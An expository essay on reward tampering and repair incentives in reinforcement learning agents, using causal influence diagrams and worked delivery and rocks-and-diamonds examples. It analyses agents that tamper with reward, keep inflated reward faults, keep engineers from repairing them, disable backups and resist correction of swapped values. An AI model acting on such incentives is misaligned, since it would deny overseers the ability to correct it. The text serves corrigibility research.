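# When an AI agent has a reason to repair its own damaged reward sensor

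## How an agent gets its reward, and what counts as a motive to repair

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that chooses actions to maximize its total of a number called reward. Its designers try to set the reward so that collecting it means doing the task they want, for instance by giving one point for each parcel that reaches its address. Simple textbook models compute the reward directly from the true state of the world. In a working machine, the reward is produced by physical parts and software, any of which can break. Instruments take a measurement, a program turns it into a score, and people sometimes send corrections that change the program.

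Most research on this machinery concerns tampering, in which an agent inappropriately influences the parts that produce its own reward. An agent that can reach those parts may collect more reward by interfering with them than by doing its task, and researchers have worked out designs that give it no reason to interfere. But the parts also fail by accident, and then it matters whether the agent has a reason to repair them. In work on corrigibility, which means cooperating with human correction, agents are expected to repair broken safety measures. A design that makes an agent leave its reward machinery alone might also keep it from repairing that machinery when it breaks.

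### From the doorstep to the number

Suppose an agent drives a delivery vehicle and has to bring a parcel to a customer's address. A satellite receiver reports the vehicle's coordinates. A program compares them with the address on the order and gives the agent a reward of 10 if the two are within twenty metres of each other, and 0 otherwise.

The receiver is the *reward sensor*, which supplies information about the world, and the program is the *implemented reward function*. The customer can also send feedback through a phone app, for example that the entrance is on a side street, and the delivery company uses it to update the program. The route this feedback takes is the *data channel*. The sensor, program and user data together make up the *reward process*, a term from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021).

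In the model of reward learning in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), each piece of user feedback depends on the person's preferences, which the agent cannot see, and on what the agent has done so far. For example, a vehicle that never stops where customers can see it will get different feedback from one that does. The reward at each step depends on the current state and all the feedback up to that point.

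The designers have in mind an *intended reward function*, which would pay for exactly the task they want: 10 if the parcel is at the door. What the agent receives is the *observed reward*. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Everitt and colleagues, with t for the time step:

- reading: O_t = O(S_t; C_t)
- observed reward: R_t = R(O_t; Θ_t)
- intended reward: R(S_t; Θ_intended)

Here S_t is the true state of the world at time t, C_t is the condition of the sensor, and Θ_t is the implemented reward function. The observed reward can differ from the intended one because the sensor misreports the state or because the implemented reward function scores a correct reading wrongly.

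| Situation | Parcel is at | Reading | Observed reward | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything works | customer | customer | 10 | 10 |
| Receiver stuck on the depot's coordinates | customer | depot | 0 | 10 |
| Receiver stuck on the customer's coordinates | depot | customer | 10 | 0 |
| Program holds the wrong address | customer | customer | 0 | 10 |

Some variation in the reading is harmless. A receiver loses accuracy between tall buildings, but a vehicle that drives between them hasn't tampered with anything. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with the reading when it pushes the relation between the reading and the relevant facts outside its intended range, for example by wrapping the antenna in foil. An agent tampers with the program when it violates the conditions under which the designers expect the program to match their intention, for example by rewriting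 the code or dodging the customer's corrections.

### A graph of the decision

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph that shows what an agent decides, what it is trying to maximise, and how the two connect. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for utilities (the numbers whose expected sum the agent maximises), and round nodes, also called chance nodes, for everything else that matters. A solid arrow into a round node or a diamond means that one thing can causally affect another. Arrows into a square, usually dotted, are *information links*, which show what the agent can observe when it decides. The agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing, can depend only on these observations.

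In the vehicle's diagram, a square (D) represents the choice of what to do next. Arrows run from D to two round nodes, one for the parcel's location (S) and one for the receiver's condition (C). D affects C because the vehicle can restart its receiver and could also spoil it. Arrows run from S and C to the reading (O), and from O to a diamond (U) for the observed reward. The implemented reward function also has an arrow to U, but D has no arrow to that function because this vehicle cannot change the program. The state of the roads affects both S and a traffic report, and the report has a dotted arrow into D.

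Two routes now lead from the decision to the reward:

- D → S → O → U
- D → C → O → U

The vehicle earns reward by moving the parcel on the first causal path and by changing the receiver on the second. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, draws the same contrast for an agent that can alter its reward function. The designers want the agent to get reward through the state of the world, and getting it by altering the reward function is tampering. This contrast doesn't separate repair from tampering, because a vehicle that mends a dead receiver and one that fakes an arrival both use the second path, through the arrow from D to C.

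### The path rule and the definition behind it

Everitt, Carey and colleagues gave the general rule in *Agent Incentives* (2021). An agent can have an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable, meaning a reason to influence it because the agent's utility can change through it, only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forward) runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the utility. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether it exists depends on the probabilities and utilities involved.

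The formal definition compares two expected utilities. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, in a given situation, if for every optimal policy π there is some alternative decision d such that

E_π[ U_{X_d} | pa ] ≠ E_π[ U | pa ]

U is the agent's total utility, and E_π is its expected value when the agent follows π. The letters pa (for "parents") stand for what the agent observes before it decides, which is the values of the variables with information links into the decision. X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took the value X_d while everything else went on as it does under the agent's actual decision.

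That last quantity is hard to picture because it mixes two courses of action. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it through every other route. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if changing the first copy alone changes its utility.

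Suppose the vehicle's receiver works and the vehicle can either drive or wait at the depot. Driving is optimal and yields a reward of 10. Let X be the reading and d be waiting. If the vehicle had waited, the reading would have shown the depot. If the program received that reading with the parcel still on the customer's doorstep, the reward would be 0. Since 0 differs from 10, there is an instrumental control incentive on the reading. There is no such incentive on the vehicle's mileage. Waiting would have changed the mileage, but the program doesn't use it, so the reward would still be 10. There is none on the weather either, because waiting would not have changed it.

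Under this definition, an agent can have an incentive on a broken part's condition even when repairing the part isn't worthwhile. Suppose the receiver is stuck on the depot's coordinates, and the vehicle can either drive as usual or restart the receiver first. Restarting takes so long that the vehicle loses 12 in reward from other deliveries. (The diagram needs an extra arrow for this, directly from D to U.) Driving as usual yields 0 and restarting first yields 10 − 12 = −2, so the best policy leaves the receiver alone. But if the receiver were in the condition a restart would produce, while the vehicle still drove as usual and lost no other deliveries, the reward would be 10. The vehicle therefore has an incentive on the receiver's condition. The *repair value*, here 10, is what the agent gains, by its own objective, from having the part working instead of broken, before subtracting any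 reward lost by repairing it.

The definition covers a single decision, but a vehicle makes thousands. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend it to many decisions. An analyst can hold all but one decision fixed, though this ignores how later decisions would adapt. The analyst can also treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, though this doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to.

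### What an observation is worth

A part can also matter because it tells the agent something. The *value of information* of a variable is how much better the agent can do, by its own objective, if it learns the variable before deciding:

value of information of X = (best expected U if the policy may use X) − (best expected U if it may not)

The agent chooses its best policy separately for each side of the subtraction. Suppose two bridges lead to the customer, exactly one is open, and each is equally likely to be the open one. The vehicle has time to try only one. Without a traffic report, it arrives half the time, for an expected reward of 5. With a report that is right nine times in ten, its expected reward is 9. The report is therefore worth 4, and if the radio that receives it breaks, the vehicle gains 4 from having the radio work again.

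Many observations have no value to an agent. In a diagram with one decision, an observation can have value only if it carries information about the utility beyond what the agent's decision and its other observations already provide. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn, for whom the weather forecast has value but the arrival of the morning newspaper does not.

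On the graph, every path from the radio to the reward passes through the vehicle's own choice of bridge, which is not true of the receiver. When a variable can affect the reward only through the agent's own actions, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent can have a reason to influence that variable only to make it more informative. An agent acting alone can always ignore an observation, so the value of information never falls below zero. A broken part that only informs such an agent may therefore give it a reason to repair, or no reason either way, but never a reason to keep the part broken. This can fail among several agents, since an opponent who knows that the agent is better informed may behave differently. If the part feeds the reward function, even an agent acting alone may have a reason to keep it broken.

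### Motive, ability and accident

"Motive" here refers to expected utility and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. An agent can have a motive in this sense without a running reward signal. Everitt and colleagues note that a system trained in advance and then frozen receives no reward in use, but its training reward can still predict what it does, as long as it acts as if it were maximising that reward.

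An agent can have a motive to repair its sensor without being able to do so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. The pilot would benefit greatly from knowing the altitude but has no way to learn it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) explains that an older measure, value of control, likewise covers an agent's need to influence a variable but not its ability to do so. The instrumental control incentive requires both. If the manufacturer seals the receiver so that the vehicle cannot restart it, the arrow from D to C disappears and so does the incentive, even though a working receiver would be just as useful to the vehicle as before. Someone watching a vehicle drive around with a dead receiver cannot tell from that alone whether it is unable to make the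 repair, would lose more than it gained by making it, or has nothing to gain.

Repairs can also happen for unrelated reasons. Suppose the vehicle's map display freezes, the vehicle restarts its whole computer to clear it, and the restart happens to revive the receiver. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for such cases. An outcome was the reason for an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so the money was intended. He would still light it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect. By the same test, if the vehicle would restart its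 computer even when the receiver was sure to recover by itself, it is not restarting in order to repair the receiver, and these repairs will stop once someone fixes the map software.

A restart might be too slow to be worthwhile for either the map or the receiver alone, but worthwhile for both. Ward and colleagues refine their test to count both outcomes as intended in such cases. The refined test guarantees sets of outcomes together and keeps only the smallest set that satisfies the test. They also apply it to the agent's own model of the world, so a vehicle whose model contains no broken receiver cannot intend to repair one. Their criterion on the graph is the same directed path that the instrumental control incentive requires. Carey defines a broader *impact incentive*, which covers both intended and unintended influence. It requires only that the decision can affect the variable and can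 affect some utility, possibly along separate paths. The revived receiver could meet this definition even if the vehicle's reward did not depend on the receiver.

### Restore, indifferent, leave broken

The repair value of a broken part can be positive, zero or negative for any agent. It is positive for a delivery vehicle whose receiver is stuck on the depot's coordinates, because the vehicle gets no reward for its deliveries and so has a motive to restore the receiver. It is zero for a vehicle with a broken mileage counter that affects neither its reward nor its choices, so that vehicle is indifferent to the repair. It is negative in a hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes it seem to be at its destination, and stops driving. The car has a motive to leave the receiver broken because a working one would only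 make it drive to earn the reward it already gets standing still.

The instrumental control incentive does not distinguish the first of these vehicles from the car that has stopped driving. Its definition contains a "not equal" sign, so it holds whenever the receiver's condition affects the reward, in either direction. To tell a motive to restore the receiver from a motive to leave it broken, we need to compare the reward the agent can expect with the receiver working and the reward it can expect with the receiver as it is.

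## Describing the damage and calculating the repair value

Before anyone can make that comparison, the diagram has to include the damage. Four questions settle how to draw it:

- Which part is broken: the implemented reward function, the sensor or the data channel?
- Did it break before the agent's decision, or will it break later?
- Would it have broken whatever the agent did?
- Does the agent know?

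### Drawing the damage

The 2021 model of Everitt and colleagues has a place for each answer. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The extended model adds a variable for the intended reward function and a series of variables, Θ_1, Θ_2 and so on, for the implemented one. A probability distribution describes how the implemented function changes from one step to the next:

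P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ_intended, S_t, A_t)

A_t is the agent's action at time t, so the next reward function can depend on the present one, what the designers want, the state of the world and what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues use this distribution to model the users' updates and the agent's tampering, but it can also represent accidents and repairs.

The example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function has two numbers, one setting the reward per diamond in the area and the other the reward per rock. The designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the function starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two special tiles, each of which flips the sign of one number. A *standard agent*, meaning one that maximises its total observed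 reward, sets both numbers to +1 rather than the intended values and collects both rocks and diamonds.

In this notation, a damaged reward function is a wrong value of Θ_t. A damaged sensor is a bad value of C_t, the sensor's condition, which has an arrow to the reading O_t. For one kind of agent that learns from users, the model replaces Θ_t with the users' feedback, written F_t here. Normally an arrow runs from Θ_intended to F_t, but if the data channel is dead, F_t is the same whatever the users want.

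An analyst could also represent a stuck receiver by fixing the reading at "depot" and deleting every arrow into it. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) list this as one of four basic changes: fixing a variable, fixing the rule that generates a variable, adding a variable and removing one. They prove that every causal change to a diagram is a combination of these four. But deleting the arrow from C_t to O_t leaves the agent no way to repair the receiver. To study repair, the analyst should keep that arrow and represent the damage in the value of C_t.

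What the agent can still change depends on when the damage occurs. An agent choosing A_t cannot affect Θ_t, which comes earlier. If the reward function is already broken, the arrow from A_t to Θ_{t+1} represents a repair. If the function is intact but a thunderstorm is coming, the same arrow represents prevention, such as parking the delivery vehicle under a roof.

Lightning that corrupts the vehicle's program is a new round node with an arrow to Θ_{t+1} and no arrow from any of the agent's actions. If the vehicle's own rough driving shook a memory chip loose, the arrow starts at one of its earlier actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a similar case in which a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. A standard agent considers only future reward, so the cause of past damage doesn't affect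 whether a repair is worthwhile. The cause does matter for whether the agent could have prevented the damage, and for any agent whose objective refers to what would have happened had it acted differently. The probability of the lightning is often unknown. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend these models to allow starting variables with no probability distribution, so an analyst can work through each possibility separately.

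An agent can know about damage in two ways. It can observe the receiver's condition and act on it if there is an information link from C_t to the decision. It may also take the damage into account earlier, when it chooses its policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls a change *pre-policy* if agents know about it before choosing their policies, and *post-policy* if it comes afterwards, so they keep policies chosen for an undamaged world. Mishra and colleagues extend the distinction to agents that see some changes and miss others.

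*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the weather using a station's report. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". Suppose the agent learns of this and is rewarded for matching a different station's observations. A capable agent then stops repeating the report and estimates the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy it usually is. If it were instead rewarded for matching the jammed gauge, "no wind" would always earn full reward, and the agent would have no reason to change its answer even though it knew about the fault.

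### Other reasons to care about a reward function

A reward function affects an agent's reward directly, but it could also have indirect effects. Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions that rule out these indirect effects, and a repair can violate any of the three.

They assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. On the graph, no arrow runs from Θ_t to a later state. In their example, the assumption fails when an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. A repair can also violate the assumption. Suppose delivery vehicles at a shared loading bay can read one another's programs and give way only to vehicles whose program is intact. A vehicle with a corrupted program gets to the bay sooner if it restores the program, whatever reward the program gives.

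The reward function must also be *uninformative* about the world, meaning that knowing it doesn't help to predict the next state once the present state and action are known. This fails if a customer who wants parcels at the side entrance also unlocks the side gate. The vehicle can then infer that the side gate will be open from an intact program that rewards deliveries to the side entrance. If the program becomes corrupted, the vehicle may have a reason to restore it just to recover this clue.

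Finally, they assume that reward functions are *state-based*, meaning that the score for a future time step depends only on the state of the world at that step, and not on which reward function will be running by then. Designers would break this assumption if they added a point for every hour in which the program passes an integrity check. The agent would then have a direct reason to restore a program that fails the check. In their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues considered the reverse, a utility function that penalizes the agent for modifying itself. They found it unnecessary for the design they favoured. They also pointed out that some modifications are useful, such as those that save computing time, and that it may be hard to write a function that allows only those. The same problem applies to repairs, since a penalty on every change to the program would also penalize fixing it.

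Even if all three assumptions hold, a standard agent can gain by changing its reward function, because its reward at each step comes from whatever function is running then. The assumptions matter more for agents designed not to gain directly from such a change. If any of the assumptions fails, such an agent may again have a motive to change the function, either to repair it or to tamper with it.

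### What the graph leaves open

By the path rule, a graph can prove that an agent has no motive to repair a part, but a directed path through the part doesn't prove that the agent has a motive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) calls a graph "compatible with" an incentive if the incentive exists for at least one choice of probabilities and rewards.

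Carey and colleagues prove that every such path is compatible with an incentive, and their proof can be adapted to repair. They let each variable be 0 or 1 and let every variable on the path copy the one before it, so the agent's utility is 1 if it chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. For repair, let the path be D → C → U, where C copies the agent's decision D and is 1 if a part works and 0 if it is broken. The agent has a motive to restore the part if U = C, and a motive to leave it broken or to break it if U = 1 − C. Both cases have the same graph, so no rule that uses only the graph can distinguish them.

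*Agent Incentives* also acknowledges that graphs don't help compare the strength of different incentives. This matters when a part both informs the agent and affects its reward. The agent may want the information from a working part and the extra reward from a broken one, and only numbers can show which is worth more.

The number to calculate is the repair value:

repair value = (best expected total if the part works) − (best expected total if the part stays broken)

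"Total" means whatever the agent maximises. As with the value of information, each term assumes the best policy for its own case, and both allow the agent the same amount of time. To find out whether the agent will make the repair, one can replace the first term with the best total it can still reach after giving up whatever the repair requires. Small problems take a few lines of arithmetic, and larger ones can be handled with PyCID, an open-source Python implementation of causal influence diagrams.

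### Ten objects

This example and its numbers are invented, but the rocks and diamonds come from the grid. An agent has time to deliver ten objects, and at least ten diamonds and ten rocks are within reach. A repair takes as long as one delivery. The intended reward is +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, given once, on delivery. The sensor works, so the agent's reward function always gets a correct count, but the function is damaged. The agent knows what rewards the damaged function gives.

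In Everitt and colleagues' pseudo-code, a standard agent predicts the rewards it would receive under each possible policy and picks the policy with the highest expected sum. This procedure doesn't use the intended reward function. With an intact reward function, the best policy is to deliver ten diamonds, for a total reward of 10.

Suppose the damage swaps the two values, so that diamonds earn a reward of −1 and rocks earn +1. The agent can deliver ten rocks and still get 10, so the repair value is 10 − 10 = 0. If the damage makes everything worth 0, the agent gets 0 whatever it delivers, and the repair value is 10 − 0 = +10. If the damage makes everything worth 2, the agent gets 20 for any ten objects, and the repair value is 10 − 20 = −10.

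In all these cases, a repair leaves time for nine diamonds, for a total of 9. The agent repairs the sensor if 9 is more than it can get without the repair. The table adds a fourth fault, which halves both values.

| Damage | Pay per diamond | Pay per rock | Best total if left broken | Repair value | Does the agent repair? | Intended reward for what it delivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
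| Values swapped | −1 | +1 | 10 | 0 | No | −10 |
| Everything worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 | Yes | 9 |
| Everything worth 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | −10 | No | Between −10 and 10 |
| Values halved | 0.5 | −0.5 | 5 | +5 | Yes | 9 |

Halving the values does not in itself harm the designers, since the agent would still deliver all ten diamonds without a repair. But the agent gives up one diamond to repair the function, because each of the other nine then earns twice the reward. Swapping the values is the worst outcome for the designers, since the agent delivers ten rocks, but the agent gains nothing from a repair and won't spend any time on one.

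The repair value here depends only on the larger of the two rewards that the damaged function gives for the objects. If m is that reward, or 0 if both rewards are negative, the repair value is 10 − 10m, and the agent repairs the function only if m is below 0.9. A standard agent's choice depends on how easily it can get reward, so the accuracy of its reward function matters to it only when an inaccurate function gives low rewards.

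These sums also depend on when the damage happens and what the agent knows about it. Suppose the function is intact now but will make everything worth 0 after the fifth delivery, and the agent can prevent this by using the time for one delivery on protection. It gets 5 without protection and 9 with it, so it protects the function. If the coming fault will make everything worth 2 instead, the agent gets 5 + 10 = 15 by letting it happen. It would then turn down protection even if that took no time, because an intact function would give it only 10.

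An agent that doesn't know about the swapped values delivers ten diamonds as usual. Its observed reward is −10, while the intended reward is +10, so the designers benefit from its ignorance. Although repairing the function would raise its observed reward by 20, the agent has no motive to repair a fault that its calculations don't include. But an agent that learns from its rewards will get −1 for the first diamond and may soon switch to rocks.

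The agent may also know that something is wrong without knowing what. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that everything is worth 0 and a 40% chance that everything is worth 2. If it leaves the reward function alone, its expected total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8. The repair value is 2, and the agent repairs the function because doing so yields 9. If it could first find out which fault it has, at no cost, it would repair the function only if everything is worth 0, for an expected total of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4. A diagnostic tool would therefore make this agent less likely to repair its reward function.

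### Keeping a generous fault

Two published proofs cover the extreme form of the case in which everything is worth 2. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can rewire its reward so that every later step gives a higher reward than any genuine one. It proves that an agent maximising expected reward will rewire itself this way whenever it can, whatever it believes about the state of the world. The proof requires the rewired reward to be higher than every genuine one, so it doesn't apply to a fault like the swapped values.

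The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues studies agents that score each future step with the utility function they will have at that step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The paper proves that no policy does better than switching to a function that always returns 1, which gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. This includes policies that later switch back to the original function, so restoring it can never increase the total. The proof is about agents that alter their own reward, but the totals are the same if lightning causes the change.

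The 2016 paper illustrates its result with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. The proofs don't include anyone who might change it back. A milder outcome is also possible, according to the paper, in which the agent doesn't care whether people shut it down.

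Everitt and colleagues mention that the standard agent has no motive to tamper if its reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state. This exception is reliable only if the function will stay that way. Suppose everything is worth 2 to the agent, as before, but an engineer will restore the function after the fifth delivery. The agent can then expect 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15. If it can keep the engineer out by giving up two deliveries, it gets 8 × 2 = 16, so it has a motive to prevent the repair even though it didn't cause the fault.

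## Agents that judge the future by their present reward function

A standard agent has a motive to keep a sensor fault that inflates its reward. Designers can remove this motive by making the agent score its predictions of later steps with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function.

Let k be the present step and m the last one. The two kinds of agent maximize the expected values of different sums:

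- standard agent: R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)
- current-reward-function agent: R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

Both sums assume a working sensor, so the true state S_t replaces the reading. Suppose the agent with time for ten deliveries has an intact reward function and could rewrite it to make everything worth 2. A standard agent predicts a total of 20 from the rewrite. A current-reward-function agent scores the same future with the intact function, under which even ten diamonds are worth only 10, so it gains nothing from the rewrite. Its score might be higher if its present function gave larger rewards, but Θ_k is already fixed when the agent acts at step k.

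The agent must be able to apply its reward function to situations it only imagines. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid where words on the floor spell out the reward function and the agent can push them around. The grid had more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. A current-reward-function agent left the words alone and collected diamonds. It earned less observed reward but did the intended task much better. It had learned to predict rocks and diamonds separately, and it pursued whichever its current reward function rewarded. If it pushed the reward word by accident, it could switch to rocks and would then have no reason to push the word back.

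Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how the program searches for proofs alongside its ordinary work and rewrites its code once it has proved that the change gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The utility function is part of the code, so the machine may replace that too, but only with one that is provably better according to the old one. If a hardware fault had already corrupted the utility function, the machine would evaluate a proposed repair by the corrupted values.

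Because the agent consults a new Θ_k at every step, its later actions can work against its earlier ones. In the grid, it might push rocks into the goal area and then, after the user corrects its reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called *time-inconsistency* (TI). Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that account for TI when they plan (*TI-considering*) from agents that do not (*TI-ignoring*), and the two respond very differently to damage.

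### Foreseeing later choices

The 2021 paper gives pseudo-code for both. The TI-considering algorithm starts at the end of the agent's run and works backwards:

1. Take the last decision. For every state the world might be in and every reward function the agent might have by then, find the action that this function scores highest.
2. Go back one step. For each state, reward function and action, predict the next state and the next reward function, and look up what the agent will do from there. Score that whole future with the function held at the earlier step, and keep the best action.
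3. Repeat until the present step, and take the action found for the actual state and the actual reward function.

In symbols, the score of an action a_k in state s_k with reward function θ_k is

Q(s_k, θ_k, a_k) = E[ R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k) | s_k, θ_k, a_k, π*_{k+1}, …, π*_m ]

where π*_{k+1}, …, π*_m are the choices already worked out for the later steps. Those choices maximize the later reward functions, but the formula scores their results with θ_k.

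Suppose an agent can act only twice, and its reward function has already been swapped so that rocks earn +1 and diamonds −1. It can use its first action either to deliver something or to repair the function. With its second action, it will deliver a rock if the function is still swapped and a diamond if the function has been repaired. Delivering a rock first therefore leads to two rocks, for a total of 2. Repairing first leads to one diamond, which the present function scores at −1, so the agent delivers a rock instead of making the repair.

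Now suppose the reward function is intact, but its rewards for diamonds and rocks will swap after the first step unless the agent spends that step protecting it. If the agent delivers a diamond first, it will deliver a rock at the second step, and the intact function scores this at 1 − 1 = 0. Protecting the function first leads to a diamond at the second step, for a total of 1, so the agent protects it.

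On the graph, the relevant path is

A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3

where R_3 is the reward at step 3 as scored by Θ_1. The diagram in the 2021 paper treats the agent at each step as a separate player, since the action at step 1 maximizes one function and the action at step 2 may maximize another. The later function matters to the first player only because it determines what the second will do. From this, Everitt and colleagues conclude that if the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the only motive a TI-considering agent can have regarding it is to preserve it.

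"Preserve" here means that every policy that is best by the later reward function must also be best by the present one. The numbers in the function can change as long as the behaviour doesn't, which matters for mild faults.

### Omohundro's argument and an objection to it

The path through the agent's later actions is a formal version of an argument that Stephen Omohundro made in 2008. In a talk, Omohundro says that AI systems will want to preserve their utility functions because the best way to maximize a utility function is to keep maximizing it rather than another one. His example is an agent that loves books, which a mutation or a malicious arsonist could turn into an agent that burns them. The original agent has a strong reason to guard against this. By the same argument, once the agent burns books, it has an equally strong reason to prevent anyone from turning it back.

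Omohundro lists three exceptions, two of which correspond to assumptions in the 2021 paper. A utility function may refer to its own stored value, in which case it isn't state-based. An agent may also add a preference for retaliation to its utility function and show this to others as a deterrent, in which case the function isn't private. In the third exception, the utility function takes up so much storage that the agent gains by deleting parts it doesn't expect to use.

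Agents may also accept a change when the alternative is worse. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) mentions shutdown as such an alternative. Whether a threat of shutdown would get a damaged agent to accept repair depends on the fault. With swapped values and ten deliveries to go, the agent would choose shutdown, because it expects 0 from being shut down and −10 from being repaired and then delivering ten diamonds. If the fault instead made rocks worth 1 and diamonds worth 0.2, the ten diamonds would be worth 2 to it, and it would choose repair.

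Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that abandoning a goal isn't a failure to do what the goal requires, because the agent no longer has that goal. Their conclusion is about what rationality requires, and it doesn't change how the TI-considering agent calculates. That agent uses its present reward function to score all later steps and adds up the scores, so a change that makes its later choices worse lowers the total. It would have no motive to avoid such a change if it counted only the very next state, because its next reward function first affects the action it takes after reaching that state.

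### Prevention and repair

Suppose the values are already swapped for the agent with ten deliveries. If nobody repairs the function, the agent will deliver ten rocks, which the swapped function scores at 10. If someone does, it will deliver ten diamonds, which the swapped function scores at −10. The repair value is −10 − 10 = −20. A standard agent was indifferent to this fault, but the TI-considering agent has a motive to resist repair. It would resist even if keeping an engineer away used up the time for nine deliveries, because the one remaining rock would still give it a total of 1, compared with −10 after a repair.

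If the function is intact and the swap is due just before the first delivery, the same calculation instead favors preventing the swap. The intact function scores ten diamonds at 10 and ten rocks at −10, so prevention is worth +20. The agent would rather spend the whole day protecting its program and deliver nothing than let the swap happen.

If the function now assigns 0 to everything, every future totals 0, and the repair value is also 0. A standard agent would give up a delivery to repair this fault. The TI-considering agent has no reason to repair it, but it has no reason to refuse either, because the delivery it would give up is also worth 0 to it.

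The asymmetry is general. Write V_a(b) for the total that reward function a gives to the behaviour that is best according to function b. If the three assumptions hold and the function doesn't change again afterwards, then

- repair value = V_broken(intact) − V_broken(broken), which is never above 0
- value of prevention = V_intact(intact) − V_intact(broken), which is never below 0

No behaviour scores higher on a reward function than the one that is optimal for it. The first line subtracts the highest possible score on the broken function, and the second starts from the highest possible score on the intact one. The table applies both lines to the four faults, assuming that an agent rewarded equally for either object delivers five of each.

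| Damage | Standard agent: repair value | TI-considering agent: repair value | TI-considering agent: value of prevention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values swapped | 0 | −20 | +20 |
| Everything worth 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Everything worth 2 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Values halved | +5 | 0 | 0 |

The TI-considering agent does better than a standard agent in two respects. It has no motive to keep the generous fault, and it doesn't waste a delivery on repairing the halved values, which never affected its behaviour. But it never has a positive motive to undo damage that is complete, and the more a fault reverses the intended values, the more strongly it resists repair. Knowing about the fault doesn't help, because the agent would still use the corrupted program to score the original program's results, even if it had a full record of the lightning strike and a copy of the original.

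A fault that is still getting worse is an exception. Suppose the values are halved now and will swap after the fifth delivery. If the agent does nothing, it will deliver five diamonds and then five rocks, which its present function scores at 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. If it restores the program first, it will deliver nine diamonds, worth 4.5 by the halved values. So it repairs the program, but it does so to prevent the swap.

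An intact agent may also arrange for its own repair. Suppose it can't prevent the swap but has time for one delivery before it happens. It could use that time to install a backup that restores the program one delivery after the swap. Without the backup, it would deliver one diamond and nine rocks, for a total of −8. With it, the agent would deliver one rock and then eight diamonds, for a total of 7.

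After the strike, however, the agent will score the backup with the swapped function. If it leaves the backup on, it will deliver one rock and eight diamonds, worth −7 under that function. If it can switch the backup off in the time of one delivery, it can deliver eight rocks instead, worth 8. It would therefore switch the backup off, and the total under the original function would be −8, no better than with no backup. The intact agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to choose a backup that it can't disable later, even one that takes longer to install.

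### Planning as if nothing will change

The TI-ignoring algorithm is shorter because it doesn't predict future reward functions or work backwards. For each possible policy, it predicts the states that would follow if the agent kept to that policy until the end, and scores those states with the present reward function. The agent then takes the first action of the best policy. At the next step, it repeats this process with whatever reward function it has by then.

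In the case with two actions and swapped values, this agent predicts a total reward of 2 if it delivers a rock first. If it repairs its reward function first, it predicts a total of 1, because it plans as if its present function would still apply at the second step and so expects to deliver a rock then. It therefore doesn't make the repair. When the function is intact and the swap is coming, the agent predicts two diamonds if it ignores the threat and one if it stops to protect itself. It ignores the threat and actually delivers a diamond and then a rock.

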